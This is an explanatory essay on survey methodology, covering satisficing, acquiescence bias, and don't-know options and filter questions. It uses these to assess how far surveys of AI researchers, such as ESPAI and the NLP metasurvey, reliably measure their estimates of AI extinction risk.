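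However, Krosnick and Howard Schuman found in 1988 that order effects were no stronger among people who were less certain of their opinions, cared less about the topic or had weaker feelings about it. In his review, Krosnick calls this the only surprise in an otherwise consistent set of studies. It is important for surveys of AI researchers because they have plenty of cognitive skill and differ mainly in how settled their opinions are. The evidence that low ability leads to satisficing is stronger than the evidence that lacking a firm opinion does.

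### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explained unstable answers differently. They proposed that people have a number of partly conflicting ideas about an issue, which Zaller and Feldman call considerations, and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. They doubted that most people have opinions as specific as the questions in a typical survey.

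A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 1% after a morning spent fixing a model that cannot follow simple instructions, and at 10% after watching an AI agent do a week of work in an afternoon. Both answers would reflect something the researcher believes, but neither is a fixed opinion.

On this account, respondents without views sample from their own considerations, so their average answer reflects the mix of ideas in the field at the time. That average is informative, unlike an average of random choices, but it would change with the news and with earlier survey questions.

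Jenke and King (2026) proposed a third explanation in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*. They asked people to choose between two options, then repeated the same question a few minutes later, after some similar or unrelated ones. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen by coin flip both times.

Rewording flawed questions barely changed this figure. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness inherent in human choice, which means people with stable preferences still sometimes answer against them. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, the summary of a talk on the same research, links the instability to mind wandering and the time people spend on the task.

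A figure of 23% has more than one possible explanation. It could arise if 46% of people flipped coins and everyone else was perfectly consistent, or if everyone had a preference but chose against it about 13% of the time, since 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 is roughly 0.23. The first case would be a problem for surveys because nearly half the respondents would have no view to measure. In the second, every respondent has a view, and surveyors can recover it by averaging or asking again.

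Jenke and King favor something like the second case, partly because decades of research have found that citizens hold real preferences on major political issues and rarely change them without a reason. But they studied policies and candidates, and they accept that everyone lacks preferences on some subjects. Extinction from AI could easily be one of those subjects for a researcher who remembers discussing it only once or twice.

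### How likely satisficing was in the 2023 ESPAI

Respondents spent little time on a very hard task. The 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones, such as HLMI or folding laundry, were asked 17,793 in total, or about six and a half each. Each question called for three numbers, so the average respondent had to give about 19. Even a respondent who spent the survey's whole median time of 16 minutes on these questions would have had only about 50 seconds per number, which is very little for anyone who didn't already have a settled view to report.

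Respondents had high general ability, but more than half did not claim to have thought enough about the topic to hold views of their own. Many therefore had less of the other kinds of ability that Krosnick mentions, which are practice with the topic and a ready-made judgment.

Motivation is harder to assess. The survey was about the future of the respondents' own field, so many of them probably took it seriously. The $50 reward works out to almost $190 an hour at the median pace. Respondents received it for taking part, however carefully they answered, so it encouraged them to finish but gave them no financial reason to think harder. Some may still have felt they owed the surveyors a proper effort in return.

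Some answers look unreliable even on a topic that AI researchers know well. Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if there had been half as much of some input, such as funding or researcher effort. Many more people than they expected answered 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% for funding means that halving it would have stopped AI progress, which few researchers can really believe. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

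### Forecasts that fall over time

The clearest errors in ESPAI are answers that gave a milestone a lower probability by a later date than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 such answers from 206 people, or 7.5% of respondents to the milestone questions, though another passage of their paper gives the number of people as 196.

A fairly small group made this error repeatedly. The 555 answers are 3.1% of all the milestone answers. If every answer had been equally likely to contain the error, about 500 people would have made it at least once. Only 206 did, averaging nearly three each, so these were not just occasional typing slips.

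A misreading of the format would explain the repetition. Someone who thinks the question asks for the chance that a milestone arrives during each period, rather than by the end of it, could sensibly answer 60%, 30% and 10% for three successive periods. This person may have thought hard about the forecast and made a mistake only in reporting it. Up to a third of the 206 also gave answers elsewhere that added up to exactly 100%, which fits this explanation well.

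But misreading a question can itself result from satisficing, because respondents who want to save effort may skim the instructions. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether a respondent read the question carefully and found the wording confusing or barely read it.

Purely random answering was rare on these questions, because only 206 people gave at least one falling forecast. Three different numbers in random order will rise from first to last only one time in six, so someone who answered six or seven questions this way would almost certainly have given a falling forecast. This check would not detect made-up numbers in rising order.

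Errors were less common in the 2022 round, when 38 of 711 people (5.3%) gave falling probabilities. The gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce, possibly because a larger share of respondents finished the survey in 2023, so more people who were losing interest may have stayed to the end. The 2023 round also covered more publication venues. Grace and colleagues do not report which respondents made the errors.

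None of this directly tests the answers about extinction. Those questions asked for a single probability, so only answers below 0% or above 100% were impossible, and the surveyors found two of those.

### Why made-up answers can push the result either way

Critics of risk surveys might assume that respondents without views inflate the estimates. To see how this could happen, suppose 100 researchers are asked how likely extinction is. Sixty hold views, of whom 40 say 1% and 20 say 20%. The other 40 have no view and make up an answer. Ten of them say 1%, 20 say 10% and ten say 50%, which some people use to mean that they don't know.

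Among the researchers with views, the median answer is 1% and the mean is 7.3%. Including the other 40 researchers raises the median to 5.5% and the mean to 11.5%.

Now suppose instead that the researchers with views are more worried, and that those without views mostly dismiss the idea as science fiction. The made-up answers then lower the result:

| | Made-up answers raise the result | Made-up answers lower the result |
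|---|---|---|
| 60 people with views | 40 say 1%, 20 say 20% | 20 say 1%, 40 say 20% |
| 40 people without views | 10 say 1%, 20 say 10%, 10 say 50% | 30 say 1%, 10 say 10% |
| Median of people with views | 1% | 20% |
| Median of everyone | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Mean of people with views | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| Mean of everyone | 11.5% | 9.5% |

The surveyors would publish a median of 5.5% in both cases, even though the people with views have a median of 1% in one and 20% in the other. If a single person switched their answer from 10% to 1%, the published median would drop from 5.5% to 1%.

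The effect on the mean depends on how many people lack views and how different their answers are:

*mean of everyone = mean with views + (share without views) × (mean without views − mean with views)*

Theory alone does not determine the sign of the last term. *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response* (2014), a set of conference slides, examined about 5,000 people's answers about political rumors and conspiracy theories. Strong satisficers gave clearly different answers from other respondents about the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, but not about "death panels", the rumor that US health reform would let officials decide who received care. The slides report no consistent pattern in how satisficers responded. Weak satisficers hardly differed from careful respondents on any topic, which suggests that mild carelessness may do little harm.

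A question's format can also push answers in one direction. In ESPAI's broader impact question, the easiest way to divide 100% among the five outcomes is to give each one 20%. Anyone who did so would have given extremely bad outcomes four times the actual median of 5%. At least half of respondents gave 5% or less and so did not take this shortcut, but a minority who did would have raised the mean.

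On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a lower median than those who had thought a lot. This is the best available clue to how people without views affected the results. If most of them were in the group that had thought little, their answers probably lowered the overall median slightly, if at all. They could still have raised the mean, because a few answers of 50% would raise a group's mean considerably while barely changing its median.

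## Acquiescence and one-sided statements

Many surveys show people a statement and ask whether they agree. Someone with no view on the subject can still answer easily, because "agree" is always an option and seldom looks foolish. *Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

The best-known risk results from Field's survey and the NLP Community Metasurvey come from asking respondents whether they agree with one-sided statements. ESPAI mostly avoids such questions, but it twice presents an argument about advanced AI without a counterargument and asks respondents to judge it.

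### Why people agree

A person who agrees that AI researchers should worry about catastrophes may believe it, in which case they will disagree when the statement is reversed. Acquiescent respondents agree with both versions.

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) describes three explanations for acquiescence, each with some evidence. The first is that some people are polite by temperament and want to avoid friction. The second is that some assume the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone they think knows better. The third, from Krosnick's theory of satisficing, is that people tend to check a statement by looking for reasons it might be true, so those who stop thinking early usually answer "agree".

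A respondent who guesses that the surveyor worries about AI may defer to that view by agreeing that researchers should be concerned and disagreeing that the risks are overstated. A sincerely worried researcher would give the same two answers, so reversing a statement does not expose this kind of deference.

A statement can also persuade people by including an argument. The polling company YouGov asked Britons whether they agreed with leaving the European Convention on Human Rights to give the UK more control over its borders, and 38% agreed while 41% disagreed. Another version proposed staying in so that everyone could enjoy strict legal protection. Respondents who had never considered the question saw a reason for only one side. Those who agreed because of that reason were not acquiescing, since they responded to the content, but they might have answered differently after hearing the opposing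 argument.

### Experiments with reversed statements

To measure acquiescence, researchers write two opposite statements and show each to a different random group. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment that Schuman ran with Stanley Presser. One group read that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 59.6% agreed. The other group read that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and only 43.2% disagreed. If everyone took a side, about 57% of the second group agreed, so a majority agreed with each of two opposite statements.

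Schuman and Presser also studied what happens when people choose between competing statements. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked half its sample whether most men are better suited emotionally for politics than women, and 47% agreed, according to HuffPost. The other half chose between that view and an alternative. The change of format affected the answers. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that it generally did so again when the survey repeated the experiment in 1982.

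Acquiescence can greatly inflate measured belief in false claims. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2022) ran six surveys in the United States and China and randomly reversed the statements respondents saw. One false claim was that, just before the 2016 election, new emails changed the FBI director's conclusion that Hillary Clinton should face no charges. When respondents saw this claim stated as fact, 44% agreed with it. When they saw the opposite statement, only 11% indicated belief in the false claim by disagreeing.

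Some of the reversed statements differed from the originals by more than the word "not", which could have affected the answers. But 35 of the 53 questions had an unambiguous reversal, and the gap was toward agreement on all 35.

Hill and Roberts estimated that acquiescence was 4.7 percentage points higher in China than in the United States. Unfamiliarity may partly explain the difference, because several statements shown to Chinese respondents were about American politics, including one about where Barack Obama was born.

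### What a reversed statement can reveal

Suppose a survey randomly splits AI researchers into two equal groups. One group must agree or disagree with the statement "AI is likely to cause a catastrophe this century", and the other with "AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe this century". In the first group 70% agree, and in the second 45% agree.

If the statements are exact opposites and people respond only to their content, the two figures should add up to 100%. They add up to 115%, so the wording made a 15-point difference.

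The simplest explanation is that 15% of people agree with anything and everyone else answers sincerely. Subtracting them from both groups leaves 55% who sincerely think a catastrophe is likely and 30% who sincerely think it is unlikely. The views of the other 15%, if any, are unknown, so the share who think a catastrophe is likely is between 55% and 70%. Hill and Roberts' correction, which assumes that acquiescence raises agreement equally in both versions, gives the midpoint, 62.5%.

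Other explanations fit the same data:

| What happened | Agree with anything | Disagree with anything | Share who think a catastrophe is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people always agree | 15% | 0% | 55% to 70% |
| Some always agree and others always disagree | 25% | 10% | 45% to 80% |
| 37.5% of people misread "unlikely" as "likely" | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The experiment shows only the difference between the share of respondents who always agree and the share who always disagree. If both groups are large, it may not show which opinion the majority holds.

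The misreading example involves no acquiescence. If 70% of respondents hold the view, 30% of careful readers and 70% of careless ones would agree with the reversed statement. Overall agreement would reach 45% only if about three in eight readers were careless. That is a large share, but a smaller one could still produce part of the gap. *Reversed Item Bias*, by Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, treats careless responding and confirmation bias as sources of such gaps alongside acquiescence. With confirmation bias, each statement brings to mind reasons in its own favor, so people shown either version may sincerely believe their answers.

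The experiment also does not show which respondents are acquiescent, because each person sees only one version. Someone who agrees could be sincere, deferential or careless.

### Whether education or expertise protects people

In a correction published under the original title, Hill and Roberts (2025) reported that more educated people appeared to acquiesce more, a result they called surprising. Survey researchers had long believed that less educated people acquiesce more, and Hill and Roberts initially found this too. But the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, a code for missing information, and removing those values reversed the relationship. Their main findings did not change.

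*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a later replication, attributes the reversal to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. On the online platform that Hill and Roberts had used, the average gap between the two versions was again large, about 12 points, and was largest among people who claimed to have postgraduate degrees. In a higher-quality panel of 3,036 people, the gap was about 5 points and was unrelated to education. People who knew more about politics did not acquiesce less either.

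AI researchers are probably more like the better panel. Surveys of them usually recruit published authors, so few respondents are likely to be inventing their credentials. But the replication gives little reason to think that a doctorate reduces acquiescence. Familiarity with the specific subject might, since people who already hold a view have less need to agree by default, but none of these experiments tested machine learning researchers on machine learning.

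### Asking for the answer directly

An *item-specific question* has answer choices that name degrees of the thing it asks about. To find out how often doctors discuss treatment with patients, surveyors can offer choices from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". In the agree/disagree version, they state that doctors usually discuss treatment with patients and ask respondents how much they agree. Respondents then have to judge how often it happens and translate that frequency into a level of agreement. Someone who disagrees could mean that doctors do it rarely, half the time, or always, since "always" is more than "usually".

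Saris and colleagues compared the formats in 14 European countries by asking the same people about the same subject in more than one of them. They used a statistical model to estimate the quality of each question, from 0 to 1. Quality is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences in the opinion being measured.

| What the question asked about doctors | Item-specific | Agree/disagree with "usually" | Agree/disagree with "rarely" |
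|---|---|---|---|
| Treating patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Discussing treatment before deciding | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Keeping the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The item-specific format did much better on two subjects but not on the third. Saris and colleagues suspect that people could not answer the question on the third well because they do not know what doctors keep from them. This is a serious limitation for surveys about extinction, because better answer choices only help people who already have a view to report.

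Earlier comparisons of the two formats had mixed results. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) reexamined the item-specific remedy in *Much ado about acquiescence* after the American National Election Study, a major academic survey of voters, had adopted it. Their title suggests they were skeptical. Acquiescence may also matter less for some purposes than for others. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* describes inflated agreement as a known problem but reports less clear evidence on whether acquiescence stops a scale from predicting what it should.

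Hill and Roberts also tried multiple-choice questions and found no clear evidence that they worked better. The choices are hard to write because people's answers depend on which other options are listed. About 20% of those who endorsed the "death panels" rumor in true/false form later picked a different false claim, that the same reform had nationalized healthcare.

The case against agree/disagree questions is therefore strongest when readers care about the percentage itself, as they do with most headlines about AI risk.

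### The Field and NLP statements

Field reports that 78% of participants agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the detailed results give 77%). Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

That overlap does not prove acquiescence, because a researcher can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that people exaggerate it. "Catastrophic risks" could also include terrorists using AI to make a weapon, which would worry someone who doubts that machines will ever have goals of their own.

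Field's other results limit how common blanket agreement could have been. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, so at most 17% can have agreed with all nine statements in the survey. Even if 17% did, 72% of the remaining participants (60 of every 83) agreed that researchers should be concerned. The effect could still be larger, because people could have acquiesced only on statements they had no view about. But acquiescence would have to be very common to raise agreement from a minority to 77%.

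The bigger problem is how little the statement requires. Researchers who think their colleagues should give catastrophes an occasional thought can agree, and so can those who think everyone should drop their other work. An item-specific version would separate them:

*How concerned, if at all, should technical AI researchers be about catastrophic risks from AI? Not at all concerned, slightly concerned, moderately concerned, very concerned or extremely concerned.*

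This wording gives respondents no statement to agree with and measures how concerned they are. It still leaves "catastrophic" undefined, and someone with no view might choose "moderately".

Some ESPAI questions already take this form. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with the current level, with answers from "much less" to "much more", and 70% of respondents chose one of the two higher levels. A majority favored more attention to safety even without a statement to agree with, so the majority in Field's survey is unlikely to be just a product of its agree-disagree format.

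Acquiescence could have more effect on Field's finding that researchers fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The main evidence for the "tool" camp is that the same people tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave. Agreeing is the less worried answer to all three statements, so respondents who tend to agree with any statement would make these three look more closely connected than they are. Field included statements that lean in both directions but did not randomly reverse any of them.

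In the NLP survey, respondents judged whether it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI "could" cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The words "plausible" and "could" make the statement easy to agree with, but only 36% of those who took a side agreed. Acquiescence cannot explain why most of them rejected the statement, and if it had any effect, it probably raised the share who agreed.

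The 64% who disagreed did not necessarily think AI is safe. Some may have expected a smaller catastrophe, or one caused by people's decisions rather than a machine's. Others may have considered the chance too small to call plausible. A researcher who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably agree or disagree.

In the 2022 ESPAI, 48% of the machine learning researchers who responded gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That is a larger share than the language researchers who agreed that a disaster was plausible. The surveys had different samples and asked about different events, and ESPAI told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that agree/disagree questions produce more alarming results than questions that ask for a probability.

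### The arguments in ESPAI

ESPAI summarizes Stuart Russell's argument about machines whose objectives do not match human values, then asks whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today and how hard the problem is. Each question has its own answer choices, ranging for example from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field", so acquiescence in the strict sense can have little effect.

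The one-sided presentation could still raise the ratings, since an unfamiliar respondent has just read reasons to take the problem seriously and none to dismiss it. But respondents did not endorse everything the argument might imply. In 2023, just over half rated the problem at least very important and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents were almost evenly divided on whether it is more or less valuable to work on now.

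Comparisons between years are more reliable than the level in any one year. Respondents rated the problem as more important in 2022 than in 2016. If the argument raised ratings by about the same amount in both years, it cannot explain the increase.

ESPAI also presents an argument, attributed to "some people", for an "intelligence explosion". If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster. ESPAI asks how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance", defined as 41% to 60%.

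Respondents were less convinced when asked to forecast the outcome, giving a median probability of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI. Some may have found the argument persuasive as they read it and then forecast more cautiously. However, the forecast covered two years rather than five, and someone who gives an outcome a 20% chance can still think it could happen. The gap between the answers therefore does not show how much the one-sided presentation mattered.

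A split-ballot experiment could measure this by adding a counterargument for half the respondents, such as that research also depends on slow physical experiments that smarter machines cannot speed up much. Adding only "others disagree" would probably change little. Kalton and Schuman found that mentioning the opposite view without spelling it out usually makes only a small difference, while a specific alternative often makes a large one. But a specific alternative can also raise a new issue, so that the two groups are not judging quite the same thing.

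### Why a probability is different

In ESPAI's extinction questions, respondents estimate the probability of an outcome. They have no statement to agree with and cannot answer "yes", so acquiescence in the strict sense cannot occur. The nearest equivalent is giving too high a probability to whatever outcome the question names.

Hill and Roberts found signs of acquiescence when they asked people how likely factual statements were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, and offered money for accuracy. One random group judged whether a proposed budget for 2018 would cut spending on food stamps by *more* than $60 billion, and another judged whether it would cut *less*. The two average probabilities should have totaled about 100%, but they totaled about 146%. On other American questions the excess was as small as 6 points. Ignorance alone does not explain the excess, since people with no idea could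 have answered 50% to either version, for a total of 100%.

The intelligence explosion question is the most similar to these, because it also asks how likely a piece of text is to be correct. The extinction questions ask about an event, which may make the effect weaker. But even a small effect would matter when typical answers are 5% or 10%. Suppose one group gives extinction or disempowerment an average probability of 9%, and another gives humanity an average 96% chance of avoiding both. The second answer implies a risk of 4%, less than half of the first. All three wordings of the extinction question that Grace and colleagues used ask for the probability that the bad outcome happens.

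## Don't-know options and filter questions

People with no view on extinction can only report that fact if the questionnaire lets them. Survey designers deal with missing opinions in four main ways:

- No opt-out: an online form will not continue until the respondent has answered.
- Permission to skip: respondents can leave the question blank or, in an interview, volunteer that they don't know, but nothing in the question suggests this.
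- A don't-know option: "don't know" or "no opinion" appears among the answer choices.
- A filter question: the surveyor first asks whether the respondent has an opinion, and puts the main question only to those who do.

### How many people opt out

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured the effect of don't-know options and filter questions in split-ballot experiments during the 1970s. In one, half of a national sample was asked whether local courts treat criminals too harshly or not harshly enough, and about 7% volunteered that they did not know. The other half was also offered the option of saying they did not have enough information about the courts, and 29% chose it.

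Filters had effects at least as large. When interviewers asked Americans whether the Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America, about 15% said they did not know. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, the figure was 38%. Across Schuman and Presser's experiments, a filter typically raised the share of don't-know answers by more than 20 percentage points.

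Schuman and Presser used the term "floaters" for people who answer a question without a filter but would opt out if it had one. Floaters had little effect on the balance of opinion about the Russian leaders. Among those who took a side, 59% agreed without the filter and 63% with it. The unfiltered figure is about what it would have been if all the floaters had answered by flipping a coin. But the gap is also small enough to be chance, so the floaters may have held real opinions much like everyone else's.

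George Bishop and colleagues found in 1983 that some filter wordings screen out many more people than others, especially on unfamiliar topics. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested in 1989 that this happens partly because a strongly worded filter leads people to expect difficult questions afterwards, so some who have an opinion decline to give it. There is therefore no single correct figure for the share of people without a view.

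### Whether opting out improves the data

The traditional argument for filters is that they remove nonattitudes. If they do, the remaining answers should contain less random error. *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability* (McClendon and Alwin, 1993) tested this with split-ballot experiments in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio, and found no sign that filtered questions were more reliable.

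Krosnick and colleagues (2002) made the best-known case against no-opinion options in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*. They analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys that offered a no-opinion option to only some respondents. People with less education and those who put little effort into answering chose the option most often. People also chose it more often late in the survey and when they answered privately rather than aloud. Satisficing theory predicts this pattern if respondents use "no opinion" to avoid work.

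Krosnick and colleagues then checked the quality of the answers by testing whether people gave the same answer when interviewed again later, and whether answers responded to a deliberate change in the question. For instance, if a surveyor raises the price of a proposed program, support should fall among people who are thinking about it but not among those who answer at random. Leaving out the no-opinion option did not make the data worse on either measure. Without that option, the people who would have chosen it apparently gave answers about as meaningful as everyone else's.

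However, consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone with no view on extinction may write "5%" in June because it sounds suitably cautious, and the same question may prompt the same answer in September. The second test is harder to pass by accident, but people can pass it by understanding the question and reacting sensibly, even if they had no opinion beforehand.

In 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock challenged the related idea that "don't know" answers hide knowledge. In two national surveys, they randomly assigned respondents to versions of factual political questions that either encouraged or discouraged "don't know" answers. Discouraging them produced many more correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but mostly because people guessed. On open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, the gain was real but small.

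To see how guessing creates this illusion, suppose 100 people who would have said "don't know" have to choose among four answers, and 28 get it right. If *k* of them really knew, the others would guess correctly a quarter of the time:

*k + (100 − k) / 4 = 28, so k = 4*

Pressing people for an answer produced 28 correct answers, but only four people had been hiding knowledge. Nobody can make the same correction for lucky guesses when the question is the probability of human extinction, because the correct answer is unknown.

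In a more recent experiment on opinions, reported in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans in an online panel whether they supported or opposed policies on eight issues, such as abortion and the estate tax. Everyone could skip questions, and a random group were also offered a "don't know" option. That group gave more non-answers but felt surer of the answers they did give. The option usually changed the estimated support for a policy by only one to three percentage points, and it mattered most on less prominent issues and among people who knew less about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien later repeated some questions with the option added or removed. One participant, who had chosen "don't know" on the estate tax and then found the option gone, wrote to them that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

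A result may change by only one to three points even when many respondents lack views. If 70% of a sample have an opinion and split 60 to 40 in favor of a policy, while the other 30% choose at random between the two answers, total support would be about 57%, only three points below the figure among people with opinions. Random answers to a two-option question pull the result toward 50%, so even many of them have little effect when real opinion is already close to that.

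In the survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), respondents split almost exactly in half on several controversies, including whether language models understand language. The field may really be divided, but widespread guessing would produce the same split.

Both sides of the dispute are probably right about some respondents. Some people choose "don't know" to save effort, and others because they don't know. Still others use it to hide an unpopular opinion, as Adam Berinsky found in research on racial integration that Elkjær and Wlezien cite. An AI researcher who thinks their employer's work might kill everyone could have a similar reason to choose it.

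Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, suggests deciding case by case whether to use a don't-know option or filter question. The surveyor first judges whether nearly everyone in the sample can reasonably be expected to have a view already. Most AI researchers probably have a view on whether progress in their own specialty has sped up, which ESPAI also asks about. Fewer can be expected to have a view on the probability of extinction.

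### Whether this applies to AI researchers

The experiments on no-opinion options studied the general public. AI researchers are far more educated. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of respondents to the University College London survey had a graduate degree. If it is mainly people with little education who choose "don't know" to avoid the effort of answering, then few researchers who have an opinion should choose it.

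Other conditions are less favorable. Researchers answer online and in private, and ESPAI asks its dedicated extinction questions near the end, when respondents are more likely to be tired.

One survey allows a direct comparison between researchers and the public. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about machines that might have feelings and perceptions of their own. Both groups could answer "I don't know" to most of the questions that asked for a rating or for agreement. Across 49 such items, an average of 3.6% of researchers and 4.4% of the public did so. The rates varied widely from one item to another:

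| Statement | Researchers answering "I don't know" | Public answering "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| AI with subjective experience could behave more morally toward humanity | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Developers should never build AI with subjective experience | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| Developers should adopt safeguards now | 2.7% | 1.6% |
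| Society should protect the welfare of humans | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Researchers opted out most often on the two items that asked them to predict how a kind of machine that may not exist yet would behave. Despite their expertise, they were no less likely than the public to opt out of these items. They hardly ever opted out of questions about values on which most people have settled views.

The higher rate of "I don't know" answers on harder items does not settle the dispute, because satisficing theory also predicts it. Laziness alone does not explain the pattern, though, since a respondent who wanted to save effort could have chosen "I don't know" on the easy items too.

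The don't-know option probably also missed some researchers who had no view. On the first statement in the table, another 23% of researchers chose "neither agree nor disagree". Some must have been neutral, but others may have chosen the midpoint to avoid admitting that they had no idea.

### What the AI surveys offered

The AI surveys gave respondents different ways to opt out, and the shares who used them differ too much to be estimates of the same thing:

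| Survey and question | Way to opt out | Share who used it |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, typical question | Leave it blank | 4% on average, 10% at most |
| ESPAI 2023, long-run impact of HLMI | None | 0% |
| ESPAI 2023, worrying scenarios | Choose "I don't understand", or leave it blank | Under 2% chose "I don't understand" |
| Dreksler and colleagues, ratings and agreement | Choose "I don't know" | 0% to 12.5% of researchers |
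| O'Donovan and colleagues, greatest worry about AI | Leave the text box blank | 13% |

The 2023 ESPAI let respondents skip every question except the broad one about the long-run impact of HLMI. Grace and colleagues note that everyone who saw that question answered it, probably because they could not continue otherwise. The 5% median for extremely bad outcomes therefore comes from a question that people without a view could avoid only by leaving the survey.

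The dedicated extinction questions asked for a number. Respondents could leave the box empty, but there was no "don't know" next to it.

The closest ESPAI came to a don't-know option was "I don't understand", which it offered in its questions about eleven worrying scenarios, such as AI spreading false information, and eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043. Between 2 and 22 of about 1,350 people chose it for each scenario, and between 2 and 18 of roughly 670 chose it for each trait. These small numbers suggest that the wording was clear. They are weak evidence of how many people had an opinion, because someone can understand what it would mean for an AI system to seek power and still have no idea whether one will.

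On the milestone questions, 185 people left at least one answer incomplete, and a few answers contained no usable number. Grace and colleagues excluded these answers, about 4% of the total. Some respondents may have meant to decline the question, but interruptions or carelessness could also explain the gaps.

Dreksler and colleagues offered "I don't know" on easier questions but not on their forecasting questions. Respondents had to enter probabilities or years to say when an AI system would first have subjective experience. Those who entered years could not answer "never", although a separate question asked how likely that was. An earlier timing question included the instruction to "please go with your best guess estimate" if unsure. Respondents later rated their confidence in their forecasts from 0 to 100, and the median among AI researchers was 51. These ratings provide some information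 that the forecasts alone do not, but they do not distinguish people with a weak opinion from those with none.

In the NLP survey, 36% of the respondents who took a side agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but some who took a side may have been guessing. If a fifth of them had guessed at random between agreeing and disagreeing, only 32.5% of the rest would have agreed, since 0.8 × 32.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.

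None of these surveys randomly varied the opt-out, so we don't know how many AI researchers would decline a question about extinction if a filter question came first.

### What high completion rates show

Some critics suspected that unconcerned researchers had dropped out of the survey. Grace answers them with a worst case in which the least concerned respondents were the 5% who did not finish and another 5% who finished but skipped the second extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at about the 47th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%. This reply is convincing because Grace makes the least favorable assumption about everyone who is missing.

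About 95% of respondents answered one of the dedicated extinction questions, although only about 41% reported having thought enough to have their own views. If a lack of views led people to skip the question, many more would have skipped it, so an answer does not prove that the respondent had a view.

The question that ESPAI respondents skipped most often asked how many years it would take until machines could do the job of an AI researcher. Respondents know that job better than any other, so they probably didn't skip the question out of ignorance. They may have found it tedious to enter three dates, or had trouble expressing the view that it will never happen.

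Blank answers seem to reflect people's willingness to fill in a box at least as much as whether they have an answer. In the University College London survey, 542 of 4,260 respondents (13%) wrote nothing about what worries them most, but this doesn't show that they had no worry in mind. A similar number, 495 (12%), didn't name the country they work in, which they presumably all knew. Some may have wanted to protect their privacy, and others may just have been in a hurry.

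### How much people without views could change the result

Suppose 70% of researchers pass a filter placed before a survey's extinction question. Of those, 47% give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, the share Grace and colleagues found for one version of the question in 2023. What share of all researchers would give it at least a 10% chance?

The other 30% have no opinion yet, so the answer depends on what they would think if they formed one, perhaps after a few days of reading and discussion. If none of them would put the risk at 10% or more, the share among all researchers is 0.70 × 47%, or 33%. If all of them would, it is 33% plus 30%, or 63%. In general:

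*lowest possible share = (share who pass) × (share of those who give at least 10%)*

*highest possible share = lowest possible share + (share who do not pass)*

The gap between the two limits always equals the share of people who do not pass the filter:

| Share who pass | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 90% | 42% | 52% |
| 70% | 33% | 63% |
| 41% | 19% | 78% |

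The first row uses a typical ESPAI question's completion rate as the share of people with views. The last row uses the share who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". The table keeps the 47% fixed for simplicity, although a stricter filter would probably change that figure too.

A larger sample would not narrow these ranges, because it adds no information about what people without opinions would conclude.

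Assumptions can narrow the range if there is evidence for them. If people without views would be no more worried, after forming them, than those who already have views, the highest possible share falls from 63% to 47%. If the worried shares of the two groups would then be within 20 percentage points of each other, the range is 41% to 53%.

ESPAI offers some support for the second assumption. Its low-thought and high-thought groups differed by only seven points on extremely bad outcomes, once the apparent swap in the published table is corrected. If people without views differ from the rest by the same amount, the 47% in the example would fall only to 45% for all researchers.

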